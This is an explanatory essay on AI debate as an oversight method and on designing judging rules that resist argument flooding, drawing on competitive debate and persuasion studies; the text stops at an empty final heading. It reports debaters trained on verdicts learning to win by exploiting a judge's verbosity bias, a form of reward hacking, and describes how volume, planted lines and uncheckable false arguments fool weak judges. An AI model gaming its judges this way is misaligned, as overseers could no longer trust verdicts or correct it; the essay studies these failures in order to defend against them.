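# Designing judging rules for AI debate that resist argument flooding

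## What is AI debate, and what does it mean to flood one with arguments?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge. The judge may be a person or another AI system, and is usually less capable than either debater. Developers can use the verdict to choose an answer or as a reward to train the debaters. Argument flooding means trying to win by presenting more material than the opponent can answer or the judge can check. Human debaters used this tactic long before AI systems did, but training makes it a more serious problem, because a system rewarded for winning will learn to flood debates if flooding wins them.

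### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem with human supervision. People can train an AI system by telling it which of its behaviours they prefer, even on tasks they could not do themselves. For example, anyone can judge whether a simulated robot has done a backflip. But this approach stops working when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point the flaw out, but the person would then have to decide whether it is real. The criticism may also have flaws of its own, which would need further criticism, and debate makes this series of criticisms into a game.

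In the simplest version of AI debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither debater benefits from covering for the other.

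The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some judges and questions but not others. Where it holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists the beaches, the February weather and the merits of Hawaii. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The full case for any answer is a huge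 tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. If both players are strong, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so the outcome is evidence about the whole tree. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a judge who can reason about a few arguments at a time but cannot sift through all of them, so the judge has the debaters do it.

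In an idealised version of debate from complexity theory, the judge is a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of its input. If one system offers a piece of evidence x and H checks it against the question q, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

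For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Bob has to pursue only one false claim, however many Alice makes. But the proof assumes that Bob always knows which half to pick.

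*AI safety via debate* also differs from competitive human debate in a way that matters a great deal for flooding. A debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made, whereas competitive debaters are penalized for every argument they leave unanswered. Without this difference, a short debate could not represent the whole tree. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that human judges might find the rule unintuitive and need explicit instruction. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the moving one. Cumulative cases are harder still, since ten weak clues can add up to strong evidence, and losing one should not discredit the rest. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only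 if the debater who offered it overstated that confidence.

The paper's one machine experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a simple classifier, saw only the six pixels they took turns revealing. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if not. So six pixels chosen by the debaters helped the judge more than six random ones. The experiment could not test flooding, because each debater had exactly three pixels to reveal and could not lie about them.

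### Training on verdicts, or only reading them

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a training method, though many people picture two chatbots arguing while a user listens. The researchers note that after training, the system can give its answer without a debate, because the threat of one has already shaped what it says.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a recent example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). As proposer, the model wrote a solution, and as critic, it attacked one. A weaker model, which the team never updated, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In preliminary runs, the critic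 had no length limit. The reward led it to write much longer critiques, though no one had instructed it to, and it was soon winning on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer text whatever its quality.

Other studies use debate only to help a judge answer a question, without changing the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate improves a weak judge's labels on code and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance. Results also vary with the judge. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while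 Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Such studies measure how a judge copes with the arguments that untrained debaters produce. Training changes those arguments, because debaters learn to do more of whatever has worked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) makes the same distinction, saying that evaluating a training method requires knowing both the judge's accuracy after a debate and how much the protocol will amplify mistakes, for instance by letting a system that believes a wrong answer persuade the judge of it. A judging rule that seems harmless with untrained debaters may therefore fail once their reward depends on it.

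### OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

Language models were too weak in 2018 to hold a serious debate, so OpenAI tested the game with people. In *Writeup*, which describes the work from late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy, wrong answers. People who understood a problem well stood in for highly capable AI systems, and someone who did not understand it was the judge. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other used any means available to defend a clearly worse one. This differs from the 2018 game, where both sides choose what to defend, but it directly tests whether honesty wins.

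The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and where no single argument was enough to prove the correct answer. Its target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

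The first debates were loose exchanges of free-text statements of up to 350 characters, judged by paid online workers. They went badly, even when the team brought in clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

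The team responded with a much stricter format. In each round, both debaters simultaneously made an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters total (roughly forty words). Each could then raise any number of objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters total. The debater under attack conceded or challenged each objection, and one challenged objection became the whole subject of the next round. After the last round, the judge ruled on the final, narrow dispute, and that ruling settled the entire debate. This is a recursive debate, which splits a claim into sub-claims and continues on one of them until the judge can decide it directly. Debaters could also cross-examine an earlier "copy" of their opponent, which human players had to approximate. This was meant to stop the opponent from changing the meaning of a phrase between rounds.

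The work continued through 2020. *Debate update* reports that Barnes and Christiano began accepting only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected for attentive people who could reason but did not know the physics. The researchers were mostly looking for ways to break their own rules, using a small set of questions and a small pool of debaters. Their reports are therefore better evidence about how debates fail than about how often they succeed, and the 90% figure is their goal, not a measured rate.

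### The Gish gallop, and talking fast

The best-known form of flooding got its name from debates about evolution. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, coined the phrase "Gish Gallop" for the style of Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated biologists. Scott, who led the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), complained of formats in which the creationist could run on for 45 minutes or an hour. She explains the tactic's success mostly by how much more effort it takes to answer a claim than to make one. A creationist can say in one sentence that there are no transitional fossils or that radiometric dating is unreliable. To answer, the biologist has to explain some geology or physics to people who may know none, and then identify the error. However many points the biologist answers, the audience remembers one that went unanswered and wonders why.

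NCSE quotes a later definition of Scott's, in which the galloper presents a mass of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot refute in the time available. By this definition, a flood can consist of true statements. Scott's evidence is weakened by her account of the audiences, who mostly supported the creationist and would have cheered anyway, so the gallop cannot fully explain the result. Her remedy was a narrow topic with short turns of ten minutes for one side, five for the reply, and two for a last word.

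Debaters use the same tactic in American policy debate, where the judges are trained. Two teams of two argue over a government policy in speeches of fixed length, and the opening speeches in high-school rounds generally last eight minutes. Many debaters read their material very fast, a practice called "spreading", from "speed" and "reading". Part of the purpose is to make more arguments than the other team can answer, since many judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded. Defenders of spreading say it allows more detailed and more varied arguments, while critics say it rewards several poor arguments over a few good ones. Unlike a lecture-hall audience, these judges take careful notes in columns to track who answered what, so flooding works because of how they score unanswered arguments, not because it confuses anyone.

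Giving both sides equal time does not solve the problem. Suppose an assertion takes 10 seconds, a refutation takes 30, and each side has one 480-second speech. The first speaker can make 48 assertions, but the second can answer only 16 of them, leaving 32 unanswered. Answering all 48 would take 24 minutes. In general, if each speech lasts T seconds, an assertion takes a seconds and a refutation takes r seconds, the share answered is a/r and the number left unanswered is T(1/a − 1/r). Longer speeches therefore leave the share unchanged and increase the number unanswered. Doubling both speeches gives 96 assertions and 32 replies, with 64 assertions unanswered.

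The example assumes that each assertion needs its own refutation, but a good debater can often refute several at once, because ten claims may share one false premise. More importantly, the winner depends on the judging rule. If the judge accepts every unrefuted claim, the first speaker finishes with 32 accepted claims. If one exposed falsehood loses the debate, as Irving and colleagues intended, the second speaker needs only one 30-second refutation and can choose its target from 48 claims, so each additional careless assertion makes the flooder's position worse. Lying can therefore be harder than refuting a lie even when a refutation takes three times as long as an assertion, but only under the second rule.

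When AI systems debate in writing, the judge's reading time becomes the limit, because a model can produce 48 replies almost as easily as 48 assertions. A judge who spends half a minute on each claim gets through only 20 of the 48 in the ten minutes that the OpenAI team allowed, without reading any replies.

Flooding can consist of many separate arguments, as in the Gish gallop and in spreading, which use up the opponent's time to reply and make it hard for the judge to keep track. It can also consist of long text, even if the text contains only one objection. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic gained from length itself because the judge favoured longer critiques. Even a single argument can flood a debate if it has too many steps to check, and each of those steps may fit within 250 characters. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build such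 an argument for a false conclusion, with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

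## Are judges swayed by volume even when no rule rewards it?

In the timed example above, the first speaker wins because the judge accepts every claim that goes unrefuted. A longer case may win even without that rule, as it did for the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained. This could happen for at least three reasons. The judge may take length as a sign of quality. The judge may lack the attention to check every claim and so miss the wrong ones. Or the longer case may contain more evidence, in which case the judge is right to prefer it.

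The right remedy depends on why judges favor longer arguments. Cutting an argument in half does no harm if the judge was rewarding padding, but it can lead to worse verdicts if the cut removes evidence. The possible reasons also lead to different predictions. If length itself persuades, padding should win votes. If judges' limited attention is the problem, they should make more mistakes as debates get longer. If judges respond to evidence, good extra arguments should help a debater and bad ones should not.

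### Counting arguments or weighing them

In the classic test, *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran two experiments on students. They varied how many arguments a message contained, how good the arguments were, and whether the issue affected the students personally.

In the first experiment, students with little at stake agreed more with a message of six arguments, three strong and three weak, than with only the three strong or only the three weak ones. When the issue did affect students, adding three weak arguments to three strong ones did not increase agreement.

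The second experiment used messages of three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. Students with little at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when the arguments were weak. Students with a personal stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three when the arguments were strong, but less when they were weak.

Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments separately, so they could tell which of the two swayed students. Students with little at stake seem to have counted the arguments, while those with a personal stake judged their quality. The results also suggest that limited attention and trust in length are compatible explanations, since people rely on the number of arguments when they are not examining each one. For a debater facing an attentive judge, many weak arguments were worse than a few. But these students could recognise a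 weak argument when they tried. A judge who knows much less than the debaters may fail to do so, even if they care about the answer and try hard.

### Persuasion by number of claims

Recent experiments with AI systems have been far larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. Each model followed one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

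The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

One of those methods resembles training on a judge's verdicts. The team built a model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion, had the AI write at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation, even though replies were selected for persuasion, not quantity. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points,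 so most of the gain probably came from something else.

These comparisons don't show whether the claims caused the persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing this by restricting the AI. In their first experiment, AI systems persuaded people more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. But the AI also wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the next experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in some conversations. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. With these limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

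The researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the restriction itself must have caused the drop. But it reduced words, claims and speed together. To separate their effects, the researchers had to rely on correlations, in which the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The drop works out to about 0.17 points for each of the 25 claims lost, a little over half the 2025 figure. That would make sense if each additional claim adds less than the one before.

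Accuracy made little difference to participants. Across the 13 groups of conversations that the team compared, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants who were given a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is evidence against the idea that people prefer volume because it brings them closer to the truth. Participants may still have been responding to content, because a false statistic looks like evidence to someone who cannot check it.

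Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular reader finds convincing. Or readers may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students did.

The team also considered whether long, fast replies might hold people's attention in a way that leaves them less chance to think of objections. Opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if this explanation were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect had kept at least as large a share of its original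 size, which counts somewhat against the attention explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Unlike in AI debate, nobody argued the other side in either set of experiments. An opponent could have pointed out which of the 37 claims were false. The participants also reported their own opinions on policy rather than deciding which of two answers was correct.

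### Longer arguments and AI judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known result on length in AI debate. Its debaters argued about science-fiction stories that they could read but the judge could not. They could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. When a debater was allowed to revise its arguments after criticism, it won more often, but its arguments also became much longer, which made the researchers suspect that length had contributed to the wins.

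In one tournament over 291 questions, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each debated with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words per argument, making six debaters, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. The debaters' Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses as in chess, rose with the word count.

Khan and colleagues attributed this to verbosity bias and capped the length of arguments in their main experiments. Longer arguments did win in the tournament, but the judge may have been right to prefer them, because 300 words have room for about three times as many quotations as 100, and a judge who has not read the story has good reason to want quotations. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and newer judges do not all share its preference.

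Padding gives a cleaner test, because it adds words without adding evidence. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to choose between two answers, then lengthened one and asked again. Earlier human checks had found that this method of lengthening hardly improved the answers. Verdicts changed after the padding in roughly a quarter of cases. GPT-4o-mini kept its original verdict 72% of the time on one set of questions and 79% on another, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 kept its verdict about 73% of the time on both.

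Length probably explains less than the whole quarter, which would be a large effect for text that adds almost nothing. The measure counts every changed verdict, including any that moved away from the longer answer and any that would have changed on a second reading of the same text.

Ma and colleagues also found that verdicts became less stable when a second model criticised the judge's decision. After one round of criticism, the judges kept their verdicts only 61% to 70% of the time. They call this a debate, but the two models were arguing about how to judge, not defending rival answers. Because the critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree with the judge, some loss of stability was likely even without padded answers.

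The number of arguments can matter separately from their length. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 court cases on which the real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, with a limit of 300 words, so a side that made more arguments had fewer words for each. Then 20 AI judge set-ups decided who should win.

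Some judges favoured the side with more arguments, while others favoured the side with fewer. In the four set-ups that used Qwen3 models, the side with more arguments won 55% to 59% of the time. In the two that used Gemini 3 Pro, it won only 43% to 45%. One GPT-5.1 set-up also favoured fewer arguments, and for 12 of the 20 set-ups this comparison found no significant preference. A second analysis, which took into account how many arguments each side made, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards more arguments, so the results don't establish that stronger judges resist the influence of quantity.

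There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, two annotators disagreed on what counts as one argument. They gave the same number for only one of 50 submissions, so the study relied on a model's counts. Second, the number of arguments varied with the model writing the submission, from about 3.5 on average for Gemini 3 Pro to about 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Gemini judge that favored Gemini's writing for other reasons would therefore appear to prefer fewer arguments.

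### Judging large debates accurately

A judge can find a long debate hard to follow without preferring the longer side. To measure this difficulty, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two other models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength, taking into account which arguments attacked or supported which others. They then correlated each ranking with one that a formula computed from the full map of attacks and supports. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

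With simple instructions, the models did best on the shortest quarter of arguments, where the correlation was 0.42. It was 0.11 for the second-longest quarter and 0.24 for the longest. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning almost removed the difference, raising the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.69 for every length.

The number of arguments was a harder problem to fix. The researchers also used three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. Even with worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments but only 0.28 and 0.33 for acts with 33 and 39. The acts differ in more than size, and these models are old. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if attention is limited, because having more arguments makes it harder to keep track of which ones have survived.

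Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they added rounds to their debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate as a judge after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. They also reviewed the debates that their human judges got wrong. Misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence had contributed to 25% of these errors, even though transcripts were limited to 900 words. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations had contributed to 67% (an error could have several causes). Inattention therefore matters even in short debates, but it was not the main reason these judges went wrong.

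### Four rhetorical strategies in AI debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested people as judges of AI debates with known answers. AI systems debated which of two suspects was guilty in a short detective story that the 369 participants had not read. Each participant read one debate, in which each side took three turns, and picked the suspect who seemed guilty. Participants earned a small bonus if they were right.

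In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a particular weakness in human judgment. They tried four strategies:

- Anchoring, in which the debater keeps returning to its opening point and measures everything else against it.
- Fallacies, such as pretending that there are only two possible explanations.
- Jargon, which presents ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
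- Verbosity, which makes the speeches longer.

The side with the rewritten speeches accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the advantage of being right. Across all four strategies, rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but its interval ran from just below zero to 22.3. The other three estimates were between 7.1 and 9.2 points. No single strategy had a statistically significant effect, and the results are compatible with all four being equally effective.

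Only the verbosity strategy is a form of flooding. It gave the debater a second relevant reason with its own supporting facts, instead of padding, which lengthened the main argument from three sentences to five and the rebuttal from five to seven. In a story about a stolen necklace, for example, a debater might accuse an innocent colonel because he had gone near the bedroom, then add that his baggy suit had large pockets. The other strategies changed how debaters presented their evidence, not how much they presented.

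When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the shorter case and did not address the added reason. In the necklace story, an opponent could have replied that the hostess had put the colonel's coat in a closet when he arrived. The 11.1 points could therefore reflect the extra length, the extra evidence or the missing reply, and the experiment cannot separate them. A judge who gives some weight to a second relevant reason is not necessarily making a mistake.

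The team first showed its debates to six AI judges, and kept a rewritten debate only if at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure how people respond to rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and may overstate the effect of a typical attempt. For the same reason, the AI judges' verdicts on these debates cannot show how often such rhetoric sways AI judges in general.

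Participants who correctly identified which side had used the biased rhetoric were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else). But only 30% identified it, and they may have been more careful readers to begin with.

### Telling the explanations apart

Petty and Cacioppo's second experiment best separates counting arguments from weighing them, and Ma and colleagues' use of padding best separates length from evidence. Neither study had two sides arguing over an answer. No experiment described here varied the judges' reading time while keeping the debate the same, which would be the most direct test of limited attention.

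One experiment could do all of this with debates like the detective stories. Some judges would read the original debate, and others a version in which one side had added either empty padding, a sound second reason, or a second reason with a flaw a careful reader could find. Half of each group would have plenty of time and half would have little. If padding won votes even from judges with plenty of time, they would be treating length as a sign of quality. If the flawed reason worked only on judges with little time, the problem would be limited attention. And if only the sound reason helped, the judges would be responding to evidence, and a rule that kept it out would make their verdicts worse. Running each version with and without a reply from the opponent would also show how much of the advantage comes from leaving an argument unanswered.

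## What happens when an unanswered argument counts as true?

Under a drop rule, policy-debate judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded, and so as true for the rest of that debate. The James G. Martin Center, an American higher-education organisation, dates this convention to the late 1970s. The Center and Garner's *Argument Talk*, a column for trial lawyers, both link the rule to spreading.

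People designing AI debates could easily inherit the drop rule. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) recommends competitive human formats as a source of ready-made protocols, starting with policy debate. Anyone who adopts that format has to decide whether to keep the rule.

### Why judges adopted the rule

The usual justification for counting an unanswered argument as true is that a judge should be a blank slate. Suppose one team says that a new tax will raise unemployment, and the judge is an economist who disagrees. If the other team says nothing and the judge rejects the claim, the judge has made an argument on that team's behalf. The first team had no chance to answer that argument and may have lost to the judge's prejudice. In AI debate, the judge usually knows less than the debaters, so its private objections are more likely to be mistaken, which is more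 reason to exclude them.

Another defence is that if a debater could first answer an argument in the last speech, the opponent would have no chance to refute the answer. A commenter makes this point on decorabilia's *LD mailbag* (2011), an advice column about Lincoln-Douglas debate, an American one-on-one format. The commenter adds that a debater who cannot answer everything has to think about which arguments matter, which is a useful skill.

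The timing defence is a good reason to ignore late replies, but not to count unanswered arguments as true. A judge can refuse to hear a late reply and still give the unanswered argument only as much weight as it deserved when the debater made it. The blank-slate defence has a similar gap, because a judge can decline to invent objections without assuming that none exist.

### How the rule rewards quantity

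The same column shows how the drop rule affects debaters. A student writes in about opponents who make three main points with three or four subpoints each. Judges often vote on the subpoints the student doesn't answer. The column's first suggestion is to speak faster and answer every subpoint, even if some answers are very thin.

Its other suggestion is to answer several subpoints together, but this works only if the reply addresses all of them. Suppose the opponent says armies need private military firms for their speed, flexibility, staffing and superior resources. Replying that the government could draft soldiers addresses only staffing, so the opponent can truthfully say the other three points went unanswered. A reply that moral considerations outweigh practical ones would address all four.

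The student also has too little time to explain why a missed subpoint is trivial, while the opponent has time to build it up in the next speech. So the rule gives both sides a reason to make many short arguments, one side to create drops and the other to avoid them. Training an AI system on verdicts under this rule would encourage many short arguments for the same two reasons.

Some Lincoln-Douglas debaters go further and plant one-line arguments, known as "tricks" or "spikes", inside a longer speech. A spike typically rules out an argument the opponent is likely to make. A trick is a line that would decide the debate if the opponent conceded it, however weak it looks. For example, a debater's list of definitions might include the claim that a policy is justified if it has any benefit at all. The opponent takes the line for a formality and spends a whole speech showing that the policy does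 more harm than good. The first debater then points out that the opponent never contested the definition, so the harm is irrelevant.

Answering that line would have taken ten seconds. Unlike ordinary spreading, which uses up the opponent's time, a planted line works by escaping notice, and the rest of the speech is there partly to hide it. Giving the opponent more time therefore only partly helps. An AI debater that can reread the whole transcript should miss fewer planted lines than a person hearing a fast speech, but it would still have to use some of its word limit to answer each one, and the other side can add them with almost no effort.

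A dropped argument does not always win, because the side that dropped it can still say that its own arguments matter more. But weighing arguments this way gives debaters a reason to attach enormous stakes to short claims. Piotrowski (2026), in *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, gives an example from Public Forum, another American school format. One team says in a single sentence, without evidence, that data centres will use so much water that they destroy the environment and cause human extinction. The other team ignores the claim but wins everything else. A judge who treats the claim as true has to weigh ordinary benefits against certain extinction.

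### Testing an argument before the opponent has to answer it

Piotrowski, who directs a school debate programme, uses the example to argue that every judge already intervenes. If the sentence about water seems just long enough to count as an argument, one can remove the mention of water, then the mention of the environment, until only "Data centers → extinction!" is left. At some point any reasonable judge stops believing that the team has made an argument, though judges differ on where that point is.

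Piotrowski also says that supposedly neutral judges often help the side that offers only fragments of arguments. They read parts of the evidence that the debater never read aloud, or use their own knowledge of the topic to connect one claim to the next. At a major tournament in 2026, he heard a team cite a seventeenfold increase in artillery, without explanation, as part of its case that Russia would start a catastrophic war. A judge who supplies the missing steps and then treats the argument as conceded has broken the blank-slate rule in that team's favour.

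By his own standard, an argument must include a claim, a reason for it and an account of why it matters, and the judge must be able to explain it back without adding any reasoning. Until it meets that standard, the judge ignores it, whether or not anyone replied. If a debater supplies the missing reason near the end of the debate, the judge treats it as a new argument that came too late.

Ryan Clark made a similar proposal ten years earlier in his essay *Should a Dropped Argument Always be Treated as a Conceded Argument?*, published in the journal *Discourse* (2016). Clark accepts that the drop rule began as a sensible attempt to restrain judges. He objects to making it absolute, because it then favours speed and has judges decide from their notes without weighing the arguments. He proposes that judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded only if it passes a prima facie test, meaning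 that it is sufficient on its face before the opponent has to answer it.

The test removes the advantage of the arguments that take the least effort to make, including most planted one-liners, because these rarely come with a reason. It also returns some of the work to the debater who made the claim. But an argument can be complete and false. "The ice cube contains air, air takes up space, so the water level must fall when the air escapes" has a claim and a reason, and a judge who knows no physics could repeat it. An AI system trained against the test would learn to write complete false arguments, so the test would make flooding harder but would not end it.

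The test can also reject good arguments. The correct answer to a hard question may depend on a step that looks like a gap to someone who does not know the subject. Piotrowski's version reduces this risk because the judge checks whether the debater gave a reason the judge can follow, and leaves it to the opponent to say whether the reason is right. If judges instead ask whether an argument seems plausible to them, they bring back the prejudice the drop rule was meant to exclude.

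### Unanswered points at the world championships

The world championships for university debaters, where two teams argue on each side and judges rank all four, don't use a drop rule. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) tells judges to think like an intelligent, well-informed voter with no specialist knowledge and no fixed view on the topic. Judges credit an unrebutted argument unless it is wildly implausible or contradictory, but they don't treat it as any truer than it was when the team presented it.

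The manual says that the number of arguments a speaker makes does not matter in itself. But it also says that an argument's persuasiveness depends partly on the number of plausible reasons behind it, so a speaker still gains by adding plausible reasons. Implausible reasons provide little support, if any.

The manual also lets a team ignore a seriously implausible point if it is marginal to the other side's speech. If the opponent's whole case rests on that point, the team has to rebut it, because judges will not rebut it for them. Under a strict drop rule, a sensible team would still choose to skip an absurd, marginal point, but could lose the debate for doing so.

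Sometimes a team cannot reply to an argument, for instance because another speaker explained it in a new way after the team's last speech. The World Universities Debating Championships then allow judges, as a last resort, to estimate how well the argument would have survived a reply. Judges therefore treat a team's silence differently depending on whether it had a chance to respond.

### What silence proves

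Suppose a debater makes 20 arguments, of which 15 are flawed. The opponent has room to answer only five, and answers five of the flawed ones. Of the 15 left unanswered, ten are flawed and five are sound. If the judge cannot tell these apart, each has a one in three chance of being sound, up from one in four before the opponent replied. The opponent's silence is therefore only weak evidence that an argument is sound, but under the drop rule, the judge would accept all 15.

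Now suppose the debater makes four arguments, three of them flawed. The opponent answers those three and has room to answer the fourth, but doesn't. The judge can therefore conclude that the fourth argument is sound, and the drop rule correctly counts it as true.

In general, let n be the number of arguments, f the number that are flawed and k the number the opponent can answer. If k is at least f, every unanswered argument is sound. If k is smaller, an unanswered argument is sound with probability (n − f)/(n − k). In the table, three quarters of the arguments are always flawed and the opponent can always answer five.

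| Arguments made | Flawed | Unanswered | Chance that an unanswered one is sound | Flawed arguments the drop rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 67% | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 33% | 10 |
| 100 | 75 | 95 | 26% | 70 |

The debater's arguments are no worse on average in the last row than in the first. But as the flood grows, the opponent's silence becomes weaker evidence that an argument is sound, until an unanswered argument is hardly more likely to be sound than one picked at random. Meanwhile, the drop rule accepts more and more unanswered arguments as true.

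The prima facie test can help. If ten of the 15 flawed arguments in the larger example fail the test and all the sound ones pass, the opponent faces ten arguments, five of them flawed. It can answer all five, so an unanswered argument is again certain to be sound. If only five fail, ten flawed arguments remain, and an unanswered argument has an even chance of being sound. If the debater has learned to make every flawed argument look complete, they all pass and the chance goes back to one third.

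These figures depend on three assumptions: the opponent never replies to a sound argument, its replies always succeed, and it chooses among the flawed arguments at random. A real opponent would answer the most dangerous flawed arguments first, so its silence about the other side's central argument would be much stronger evidence than its silence about a minor one. A judge who gave every unanswered argument the same weight would ignore that difference.

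The most important assumption is that the opponent can recognise flaws. Suppose it spots each flaw only 60% of the time. In the four-argument debate, it has enough room to answer every argument, but on average it misses 1.2 of the three flawed ones. Over many such debates, an unanswered argument would be sound only about 45% of the time (1 out of 2.2). Limiting the number of arguments would not fix this. In some arguments, neither side can find the flaw.

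In a real debate the judge will not know how many arguments are flawed, but can often see whether the opponent used all the room it had to reply. If the opponent had room for five replies and made only two, then on the assumptions above there were only two flaws, and the remaining arguments are sound. If it made all five, there may have been many more flaws. A judge could therefore give silence significant weight when the opponent had room left, and little weight when it had none. Trained debaters might respond by padding their replies to the limit, so that their silence never counted against them.

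### What a debater's choice of reply reveals

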